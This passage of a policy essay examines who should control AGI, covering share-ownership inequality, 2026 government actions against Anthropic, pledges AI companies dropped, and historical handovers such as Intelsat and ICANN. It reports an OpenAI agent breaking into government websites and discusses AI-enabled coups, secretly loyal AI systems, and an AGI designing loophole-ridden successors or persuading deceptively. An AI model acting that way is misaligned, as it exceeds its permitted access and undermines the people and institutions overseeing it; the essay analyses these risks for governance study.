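- The coefficient is 1 minus twice that area: 1 − 0.042 = 0.958, or about 0.96.

Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership, which is slightly more equal. Nobody has measured this figure directly, so he starts from a published coefficient of 0.889 for global wealth and raises it a little because shares are more concentrated than other assets. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own about 35% of all wealth and 54% of publicly traded shares.

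His estimate depends heavily on how many people own shares. If a fraction *s* of the world's people own shares and the coefficient among them is *g*, the coefficient for everyone is 1 − *s*(1 − *g*). Suppose *g* is 0.8, which would mean that shares are distributed somewhat more equally among shareholders than wealth is across the world.

| People with a stake | Coefficient for the whole world |
|---|---|
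| 40% | 1 − 0.40 × 0.2 = 0.92 |
| 21% | 1 − 0.21 × 0.2 = 0.96 |
| 10% | 1 − 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.98 |

On this assumption, the stock market loses its advantage if fewer than about 1.7 billion people have a stake. Bostrom would count people whose pension funds or governments hold shares for them, which could bring the number well above that. Counting them is fair when considering who gets the money, but most of them do not know what they own and have no say in how the shares are voted.

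The result also depends on the state project having only one member country. If the European Union, with about 5.5% of the world's people, joined the United States on equal terms, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.097, or about 0.90, which matches the better end of Bostrom's range. His calculation is therefore a much weaker argument against the coalition of democracies that Forethought prefers than against a purely American project.

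A larger difficulty is that Bostrom applies one coefficient to both "financial gains and influence". A dividend is worth the same whoever runs the company, but influence depends on votes, which shareholders hold in proportion to their stock. Someone with $100,000 of stock has a thousand times the votes of someone with $100, while citizens have one vote each. Even an accurate coefficient would measure only how unequal the stakes are, not whether people with small stakes can combine to remove whoever is in charge. Citizens can do this because they are many and their votes are equal, but small shareholders usually can't.

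Founder control can leave even large shareholders unable to win a vote. At Anthropic, the seven founders' single share outvotes everyone who bought stock in the public offering, at least on general matters. If the coefficient measured who decides those votes, it would be less than a billionth below 1, because seven people out of about 8.2 billion decide them. Bostrom wants voting rights spread widely, but in his illustration the founders might hold shares with 1,000 votes each. He also points out that three asset managers control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies, and compares them to elected representatives. The managers are less accountable than that comparison suggests, because investors can move their money elsewhere but cannot vote them out.

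He has a good reply about people in poor countries, who would have little influence through shares but none over an American state project. They would also gain something from taxes on their compatriots' dividends. His assumption that Americans would have equal stakes in the state project favors the state, because a president who controlled AGI alone would bring that coefficient close to 1 as well. The comparison gives a reasonable case for spreading the profits through markets, but very little reason to think that shareholders have a better claim than voters to decide what AGI does.

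### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clash between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how far a government can control an AI company through purchasing law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reconstructs the dates from the court's opinion. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Amodei said at the time that the department had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, and pointed out that the department was calling Claude both a security risk and essential to security. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally found Claude to be a supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered Claude removed within 180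 days.

Anthropic challenged two parallel designations in two courts, winning one case and losing the other. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had no good reason to think it would sabotage its own model. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the company's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's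 honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Lin's ruling remained in effect.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

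Hegseth gained the right to stop buying Claude and to keep it out of his contractors' work for the department. This gave him no control of the model and left the government with less use of it than before. The threat could still influence companies that depend more on military orders than Anthropic does, which is the petition's most persuasive point.

The dispute complicates the view that elected officials should automatically prevail over companies. Although only the administration had a democratic mandate, Anthropic was refusing to let its model carry out mass surveillance of the people who had given that mandate. Winning an election does not entitle an executive to do whatever no statute forbids. It would be more democratic for Congress to decide what the military may do with AI, so that the limits did not depend on a supplier's contract.

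### Stopping a release, and sharing the profits

The US government came closest to controlling an AI system in June 2026. On 12 June, officials ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline that day. The company complained that the directive did not specify the security concern, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute. Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary process for vetting advanced models for up to a month before release. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

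For 18 days, the government decided whether a leading company could offer its best models. This is good evidence that companies are not yet beyond the state's control. It is weaker evidence of public control, because the public could not judge the decision without knowing the reasons for it, and because the order rested on a law about foreigners. The order probably would not have covered an AGI that Onus used only in its own offices with American staff.

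In June, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) describes Altman's proposal that leading AI companies give 5% of their equity to US public funds. Techdirt values 5% of OpenAI at about $42.6 billion, based on the company's March valuation of $852 billion.

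A government stake in an AI company would share the benefits with the public but give the state almost no control. OpenAI's foundation would still appoint the directors, and the founders' share would still outvote ordinary Anthropic stock. The stake could also make the state a worse regulator, because a government with $42.6 billion in OpenAI would lose money whenever it blocked one of the company's products.

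### The September commitment and Congress

The accord signed at the White House on 29 September is formally called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Musk for xAI. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions by their systems, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee read the results.

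Görgen (2026) complains in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority even receives the auditors' reports. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, promised "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not name any. Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people might watch over the industry, without giving it any powers. The same day, he signed an order directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which it defined exactly as the law already defined the old term.

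Governments have been slow to learn of accidents, so it matters who receives the reports. Görgen says that an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Australia's public health system in June. OpenAI found out in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Independent researchers, not OpenAI or the US government, discovered that OpenAI's agents had also got into websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under the September commitment, a company's own directors would hear of such a case first and would be free to keep it to themselves.

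The commitment may still be a first step towards legislation, since its text includes the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). This year's voluntary audits could give legislators a tested model for compulsory ones, or an excuse to wait, particularly if the companies' own standards body opens in early 2027 as planned.

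By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law giving a federal agency power to license frontier models or to stop an unsafe one. Amodei took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, the day before the White House signing, and a bill to ban superintelligence has not become law. The executive grew more willing in 2026 to use its power over AI companies, but the public gained hardly any new means of directing that power. The June order, the Pentagon's designation and the September commitment all came from the president or his appointees. Another president could drop all three, and none of them put a company's shares, board or weights under public control.

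## What makes control temporary, and why a promise may not be enough

Control of AGI is temporary only if someone other than the holder can bring it to an end. An arrangement has to meet five conditions to count as transitional in more than name:

- a date on which the holder's control ends, or an event that ends it;
- a named successor, or a procedure for choosing one;
- a ban, until then, on acts the successor could not undo;
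- outsiders who can check that the holder is keeping to the terms;
- an enforcer whom the holder cannot overrule.

Suppose Onus announces that it will share power over its AGI "when the time is right". Onus decides when that is and whom to share with, so it could keep the AGI for fifty years without breaking its word. The announcement meets none of the conditions. A caretaker government, which runs a country until the next government takes office, and a trustee who looks after a child's inheritance both come much closer to meeting them.

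| | Onus's announcement | Caretaker government | Trustee for a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | When Onus thinks best | A new government takes office | A birthday set in advance |
| Successor | Nobody in particular | Whoever can form a government after the election | The child |
| Limits meanwhile | None | No major new policies, by convention | No spending except for the child's benefit |
| Outside checks | Whatever Onus publishes | Parliament, the press, civil servants | Accounts that a court can demand |
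| Enforcer | None | Parliament, the courts and voters | A court that can replace the trustee |

A caretaker government's weakness is that its term ends with an event and has no deadline. After the election of June 2010, Belgium's parties took 541 days to form a government, and the caretakers stayed in office throughout. In March 2011 they went beyond routine business by sending fighter jets to Libya, although parliament had voted for it. An agreement that Onus will hand over control "once a legitimate international body exists" would also have no deadline, and Onus could lobby against creating the body.

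The trustee meets all five conditions but has an easier job than Onus would. A child grows up whether or not the trustee helps, whereas governments have to create the body that would take over control of AGI, and may never agree on one. The holder of an AGI might also become more powerful than the court, which a trustee does not.

### A promise that gets more expensive to keep

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) uses it to explain why a declining state might attack a rising one. The rising state can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will make it keep the promise once it is strong.

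Suppose Onus signs an agreement to hand over its AGI in three years. On that day, keeping control for good would be worth $50 billion to the people who run Onus, and the figure doubles every year as the AGI improves. If they broke the agreement immediately, governments, customers and staff could cost them $400 billion by seizing data centres, cancelling contracts and walking out. That figure halves every year, because the AGI gets better at replacing staff and resisting seizure. These numbers are invented, but they show how the incentives change. After *t* years the two sides are equal when:

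- 50 × 2ᵗ = 400 ÷ 2ᵗ
- 4ᵗ = 8, so *t* = 1.5

After eighteen months, halfway to the handover, Onus would profit more from breaking its promise than from keeping it, but it has no reason to tell anyone. The penalty is still falling, so its best plan is to behave impeccably until the last day and then refuse to hand over control, gaining $400 billion at a cost of $50 billion. Outsiders could therefore learn very little from nearly three years of good conduct about what Onus would do at the end.

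Transferring some powers early can give Onus reason to keep its promise for longer, but how much longer depends on which powers it transfers. If the powers it gives up at signing halve the value of keeping the rest, and the penalty shrinks at the same rate as before, Onus has reason to keep its promise for two years, only six months longer than without the transfer. For that to reach three years, the powers it gives up at signing would have to cut the value of keeping the rest by seven-eighths.

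It helps much more to transfer a power that the AGI's progress does not weaken. Onus might give a public body half of a cryptographic key that every data centre needs to load the model weights. Suppose this halves the value of keeping its other powers and holds the penalty at $400 billion.

| Years since signing | Value of keeping control | Penalty | Value after early transfer | Penalty after early transfer |
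|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 billion | $400 billion | $25 billion | $400 billion |
| 1 | $100 billion | $200 billion | $50 billion | $400 billion |
| 2 | $200 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| 3 | $400 billion | $50 billion | $200 billion | $400 billion |

Onus now has good reason to keep its promise when it falls due. But the public body has to get its half of the key early, because after eighteen months Onus would gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. In practice, the penalty would probably not stay fixed, because Onus could have kept a spare copy of the weights, or a much stronger AGI might find a way around the key.

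The example leaves out conscience. Without an early transfer, refusing at the end of the third year is worth $350 billion more than complying, so leaders who would give up that much to keep their word would still hand over control. Outsiders can't tell in advance whether Onus has such leaders. By Fearon's logic, a government that doubts Onus's promise has a motive to seize the company while it still can, even if Onus is sincere.

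*Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) opened the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" could restrain people who want power. Madison's remedy was to give each branch of government the means to resist the others, which is closer to giving each party a veto than to having them sign a promise.

### Holding the AGI and doing nothing drastic

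In *Alignment is not enough*, Chan considers the objection that Onus could wait. On this view, if Onus can avoid seizure peacefully, its leaders don't need to do anything dramatic with the AGI, and the world can take its time deciding on a successor.

Chan thinks this sounds good but is implausible. He argues that companies pick leaders for how effectively they pursue a narrow set of interests, not for restraint or for representing many kinds of people. He also argues that power would corrupt these leaders, and illustrates this with a story.

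The person in charge asks the AGI for treatments for the 100 deadliest diseases and gets them, but health systems are slow to use them. So he has the AGI devise a plan to win over officials that includes a few minor threats. He then decides that inequality is keeping people ill, goes into politics to reduce it, and helps his preferred candidate into power. When an international crisis comes, he settles it as he sees fit and sets up new global institutions, believing, as he has from the start, that he is helping.

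He could have asked the AGI at any point whether he was going too far. Chan replies that remaking the world alone would be unacceptable even with an expert moral adviser, because it thwarts democracy. He also doubts that companies would build such an adviser, since the chatbots of early 2023 mostly avoided taking sides on moral questions.

Nobody might stop this person, because advanced AI could free leaders from depending on soldiers, officials and engineers who might refuse to cooperate. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. They could build secret loyalties into AI systems, such as military robots that seem safe when tested. Or a few insiders could keep superhuman abilities in weapons design, persuasion and hacking to themselves. Forethought, which published the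 work, counts the leaders of frontier AI projects among the people most likely to stage such a coup, along with heads of state and military officials.

OpenAI's staff could reverse Altman's dismissal in 2023 because the company could not run without them. A walkout would be much less of a threat to a company whose AGI did most of its staff's work. But this is a forecast about what AI will make possible, and it doesn't show that a company would intend to use the opportunity.

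Experiments give some evidence on whether good intentions last once people have power. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (2015), Samuel Bendahan and colleagues had participants act as leaders and divide money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose options that raised their own pay but shrank the group's total. In the first study, of 478 people, leaders with more followers and more discretion chose those options more often. A second study followed 240 people over time. More honest participants took less at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

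Katherine DeCelles and colleagues found a more mixed pattern in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012). When people felt powerful, they acted more selfishly if being moral was a weak part of their identity and less selfishly if it was a strong part. So Chan is too confident if he means that power corrupts everyone, but he is right that nobody should rely on a stranger to resist it. The sums in these experiments were tiny compared with what an AGI would offer.

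The experiments measured greed, but the person in Chan's story is not greedy. He overrides other people because he is sure he is helping them, and a strong moral identity might make that mistake more likely.

Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and access to frontier systems for several separate parties. These measures would let outsiders check whether Onus was restraining itself instead of taking its word for it.

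### Letting the AGI design the successor

The other objection in *Alignment is not enough* is that an AGI much cleverer than people could work out which body should control it and how to make the transfer. It could also protect itself from theft while everyone considered the plan. Planning for a successor now would then waste effort that could go into alignment.

Chan replies first that people would distrust any plan from Onus or its AGI, however good it was. The AGI might argue them out of this, but he doubts that it would be godlike at honest persuasion, and he doesn't want it to deceive people for their own good. Second, he argues that the AGI could gain time only by using or threatening force, because otherwise the US government could take it. He thinks that doing so would be wildly illegitimate and that the first use of force would make later uses easier to justify.

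Experiments in AI-assisted deliberation are the nearest thing to a test of the objection. The best known used the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (2024). It works in stages:

1. Members of a small group each write down their opinion on a question of public policy.
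2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the whole group.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system picks the winner of a simulated vote.
4. The members criticise the winning draft, and the system revises it in the same way.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points on average. A virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people, who roughly matched the British population, also used the system.

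The effects are real but modest. A result of 50% would have been a tie, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. The underlying model dated from 2022, so a current one would probably do better. But the participants only had to agree on a paragraph, with no military power or trillion-dollar company at stake. So although the experiments are good evidence that AI can help people find wording they share, they are very weak evidence that it could get the United States and China to accept a body that controls AGI.

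Later studies give some support to both of Chan's worries about persuasion. For a 2025 study of AI in deliberation, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 people in Germany. Respondents were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be worse. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. Further training made models up to 51% more persuasive and different instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive, but these methods also tended to make them less accurate. An AGI built to win support for a plan might therefore become deceptive, which Chan rules out.

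The AGI's loyalty is also a problem. If Onus would like a weak successor, an AGI aligned with Onus may design one with loopholes that nobody else is clever enough to notice.

An AGI could still be useful as a drafter. Forethought argues for an interim arrangement partly because people will design permanent institutions better after more thought and with AI assistance. The members of the interim body would still negotiate and approve the result themselves. An AGI might draft a treaty in an afternoon, but legislatures would need months or years to debate and ratify it, so its help would save less time than the objection supposes.

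### Three commitments that companies later dropped

No leading AI company has promised to hand its AGI to a public body on a fixed date. But OpenAI and Anthropic have made other promises that could have cost them a lot, and what happened to those promises gives some indication of whether a company would keep a handover pledge.

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI wrote that its main fiduciary duty was to humanity. It feared that late-stage AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

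This promise was unusual for a company and had a fairly specific trigger. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned and how likely it was to succeed, and no outsider could check or enforce that judgment. Keeping the promise would probably have moved control to another company, which the public had not elected either.

Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, points out that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer mention stepping aside. Instead, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. He promises to be open about changes to the principles but does not mention this removal.

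Under a tougher trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. In October 2025 the two companies agreed that independent experts would verify any such claim. Willison (2026), who traced the clause's wording over the years, reports that the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026, the day after OpenAI published its new principles. The parties to a contract can agree to change it, and the public, which the clause was supposed to protect, was not a party and could not object.

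In September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that policy and dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

Anthropic (2026) explained the change by what it had learned in two and a half years:

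- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high.
- Governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed for the most capable models. A report by the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

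Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that Anthropic did not want to bind itself in advance.

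That image comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows he will want to break free when he hears the Sirens. A pledge to pause had to withstand the temptation of competition, which was foreseeable in 2023. Anthropic gave up the commitment before it was tested. It acknowledges that the situation it fears, in which it would pause while less careful rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen.

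Anthropic has a reasonable defence for changing its pledge. Keeping a pledge that had become harmful would have served safety poorly, and the company made the change openly and gave its reasons. But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now regard safety promises from any AI company as worthless.

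The current policy does give outsiders more to check. Anthropic must publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. For its most capable models, if it leaves important information out of the public version, it must show a fuller one to an independent reviewer with no financial interest in the company. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those its competitors create, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, which gives the trust a veto it otherwise lacks. But the board need only consult the trust before changing the policy, which Anthropic revised four times between April and July 2026.

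Anthropic has since slowed down without having promised to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It might extend the delay in January. The shares rose by about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not punish a delay of this length. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also recently held back general releases until it could improve its tools for detecting misuse. A company can evidently restrain itself without being required to, but outsiders still cannot plan a handover around restraint that the company can end whenever it likes.

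### Rivals a few months behind

Chan thinks Onus's lead might be only a few months. Suppose the lead is six months and the successor body will take three years to set up. If Onus stops improving its AGI while it waits, a rival catches up after six months and can move ahead during the remaining thirty months. If Onus keeps going, its AGI grows stronger throughout the transition, which makes breaking the promise to Onus's advantage.

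Voluntary delays quickly use up a six-month lead if rivals don't slow down too. A six-week delay uses up nearly a quarter of it. Amodei has proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. A company that waited 90 days each time would lose a six-month lead after two models. Anthropic will start by trying a 14-day wait, which would use up the same lead after thirteen models.

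Anthropic's remaining pledge to delay applies only while the company believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic promises to hold back a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It separately promises to match its competitors' precautions if all of them can show strong safety measures. Neither promise would apply in a close race with one careless competitor.

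Rivals also weaken the case for transferring only one company's AGI, because the public body would have to compete with them. Competition does help by making it less rewarding for Onus to refuse to hand over control, since controlling one system among several brings less power than controlling the only one. But it also gives Onus a respectable excuse to refuse, because a handover might slow it down while its rivals speed up.

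A company could gain time by stopping the others itself. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that AI runs on. A company that did this would be making a decision for everyone, and the body that later took over from it could not easily reverse that decision.

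The alternative is for everyone to slow down together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the obstacle as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of a slowdown or temporary pause. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must decide the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In a July letter, AI company employees warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress across the industry, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026).

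According to Johnson, Amodei now suggests that Congress let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. This would subject American companies, but not foreign ones, to an enforcer they could not overrule.

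## Past transfers of control from companies and governments

Companies and governments have given up control of important things before, but seldom on time. The United States gave up its dominance of the first global satellite network three years late, and its oversight of internet names sixteen years late. The East India Company lost India to the British state, which then kept it for 89 years. The US Army handed its atomic plants to civilians within seventeen months of Hiroshima, but a 1946 attempt to put atomic energy under international control failed. Where control ended, either a higher authority ended it or the holder had come to need other people's cooperation more than control.

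### Intelsat

Some people now propose Intelsat, which owned the first global network of communications satellites, as a model for AGI because a company initially ran it on openly temporary terms. Congress created that company, Comsat, in 1962. Telephone and telegraph carriers owned half of Comsat and the public owned the other half. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

On 20 August 1964 the United States and a group of mostly European allies opened an interim agreement for signature. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) gives the full terms. Members paid for the satellites, owned them jointly and voted in proportion to their shares, while Comsat managed the system. The original shares were:

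- Comsat, for the United States: 61.0%
- fifteen European signatories: 30.5%
- Canada, Australia and Japan: 8.5%

No decision could pass without Comsat's support. For fourteen kinds of important decision, Comsat also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 points, which had to include at least one European member. If the members had not agreed after sixty days on matters such as a budget item, a large contract or a launch, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together held that many, so Comsat could then proceed without European support.

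Countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% in total, and everyone else's share shrank in proportion to make room. Comsat's share could therefore never fall below 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6%. (Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the starting share as 60.1%, but that would have let it fall just below half.)

The agreement aimed to have a permanent successor in force by 1 January 1970, but the interim terms stayed in force until the successor replaced them, so every year of delay left Comsat in charge. But the agreement required the members to report on a successor by January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. That conference opened in Washington on 24 February 1969, when Intelsat had 67 members, according to Comsat (1969). The members argued for two years before settling on a text that grew out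 of a compromise by Japan and Australia. It came into force on 12 February 1973.

The permanent terms, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), tied votes to use of the satellites but capped each governor's share at 40%. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the American governor could block the first route alone, but he needed three other governors to help him block the second. Comsat kept a management contract for six more years, and the headquarters stayed in Washington.

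The United States could have built the network alone. Forethought points out that it had a large technical lead, that Comsat had raised $200 million from investors, and that Comsat had ordered its first satellite before the agreement existed. But international calls required ground stations abroad, which other countries had to build or let Americans build, and the body that allocated radio frequencies gave each nation one vote. Washington also wanted a Cold War success in developing countries, and imposing a network on them would have made poor propaganda.

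Both sides also expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans accepted weak terms at first because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. The Americans got control while the main technical choices were still open, and used it to secure satellites that stay above one spot on the Earth and need simpler ground stations. After that, control was worth less to them. But in the invented example of Onus's three-year promise, control becomes more valuable every year. Forethought concedes that a country whose lead in AGI was growing might refuse the bargain the United States accepted in 1964.

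Public control of Intelsat was also temporary, ending when its members privatised it in 2001. By then, regional satellites and fibre-optic cables had given rich countries other ways to make calls, and the end of the Cold War had removed the US government's political reason for supporting it.

### Internet names and numbers

Computers find each other on the internet by number, and the domain name system translates names into those numbers. One master file, the root zone, lists every top-level domain, such as .com or .fr. Jon Postel, a computer scientist, had maintained the lists of names and numbers under US government contracts since he was a graduate student. By the late 1990s, the decision to add a top-level domain could determine whether a business succeeded or failed, and foreign governments questioned why the United States controlled it.

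In June 1998 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, decided to hand the management of internet names and addresses to a new non-profit corporation, which became ICANN. The government would oversee it at first. NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998) gave 30 September 2000 as the "outside" (latest) date for ending this oversight, provided that ICANN was stable by then. The document had no legal force, and the government itself would judge whether ICANN was stable.

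ICANN's early conduct gave the US government a defensible reason to stay involved. Milton Mueller, a scholar who took part in these disputes, describes that conduct in *What the History of Internet Governance Tells Us About the Future*, an interview with Hendrix (2025). The Commerce Department had told ICANN to let members help elect its board. ICANN put off the elections for three years, cut the number of elected seats, sidelined the critics who won them and then abolished the elections. Few people trusted ICANN with full control, so the Commerce Department kept its contract.

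Other governments complained that the United States had created a private body and then kept a special power over it, and they pressed the point hard at a UN telecommunications conference in December 2012. Six months later, Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance. Mueller acknowledges that the surveillance had nothing to do with the root zone, but the revelations made American control of any part of the internet harder to defend.

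In March 2014 NTIA announced that it would end its oversight of the internet's domain name system if ICANN produced a plan with broad support. The plan had to keep the system secure, stable and open, satisfy its customers, and preserve the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments decide together. NTIA ruled out a government-led successor. ICANN also had to become more accountable, and its new bylaws let its participating groups dismiss directors and reject budgets.

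According to NTIA's *IANA Stewardship Transition Assessment Report*, writing the plan took two years, more than 600 meetings and calls, and more than 26,000 hours of work. That work went into replacing what NTIA called a "procedural role" in approving changes to a file.

Congress meanwhile tried to stop the handover. It banned NTIA from spending money on giving up its role, first for the 2015 financial year (Congressional Research Service, 2015) and then until at least 30 September 2016, according to the GAO (2016), Congress's audit office. Senator Ted Cruz argued that President Obama was giving the internet to Russia and China. But the contract with ICANN expired on the same day as the ban. NTIA could have extended it for up to three more years but chose not to, according to Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*. The contract would therefore end unless opponents won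 a new law or a court order. Congress did not renew the ban, and a federal judge in Texas turned down a last-minute lawsuit by four states. The contract was over on 1 October, as Strickling (2016) confirmed in *Statement from Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*.

The United States kept considerable influence after the transfer. ICANN is still a Californian corporation subject to American courts. Verisign, the American company that maintains the root file, kept that job under a contract with ICANN (NTIA, 2016), and the Commerce Department still has an agreement with Verisign about .com. Becker (2019) argues in *When public principals give up control over private agents* that Washington gave up control under pressure from other states, but only after reforms had limited how far an independent ICANN could depart from existing policy.

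Those conditions partly benefited everyone else, since ICANN had avoided accountability for fifteen years and reformed when the United States made reform a condition of independence. The new arrangement has also worked fairly well. *New Book Declaring Independence in Cyberspace* (2025), a summary of Mueller's history by the Internet Governance Project, the advocacy group he runs, says ICANN has kept the registries out of geopolitical struggles. In 2022, for example, ICANN refused Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia's domains. It is less clear whether ICANN has a better mandate than the US government had. Mueller admits that participation takes time and money, so most of it comes from specialists and businesses with a stake in the outcome.

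### The East India Company

The East India Company governed millions of people in India, while its shareholders in London elected its directors. It was chartered in 1600 as a trading company. In 1765 it won the right to collect taxes in Bengal, and over the following decades it conquered much of the subcontinent.

Parliament was able to take more control of the East India Company when the company ran out of money. In 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which set up a governor-general and made the directors show ministers their correspondence about revenue and government. An act of 1784 placed a board of ministers over the company's political decisions. Parliament renewed the company's charter for twenty years at a time and demanded more at each renewal. It ended the monopoly on trade with India in 1813. From 1833 it made the company stop trading altogether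 and govern India in trust for the Crown. In 1853 Parliament let company rule continue without a fixed term, so that it could end the arrangement at any time.

Parliament transferred India from the East India Company to the Crown in August 1858, after the rebellion of 1857, which began among the company's own Indian soldiers. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who had been on the company's staff for 35 years, wrote its petition against the transfer. He argued that ministers changed with party politics and would govern India with less knowledge than the company's specialists. He was defending the company's competence just after it had lost control of much of northern India.

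The East India Company's shareholders profited from the change. The 1833 act had guaranteed them a dividend of 10.5% a year, paid from Indian taxes, and the government bought their stock in 1874 at twice its face value.

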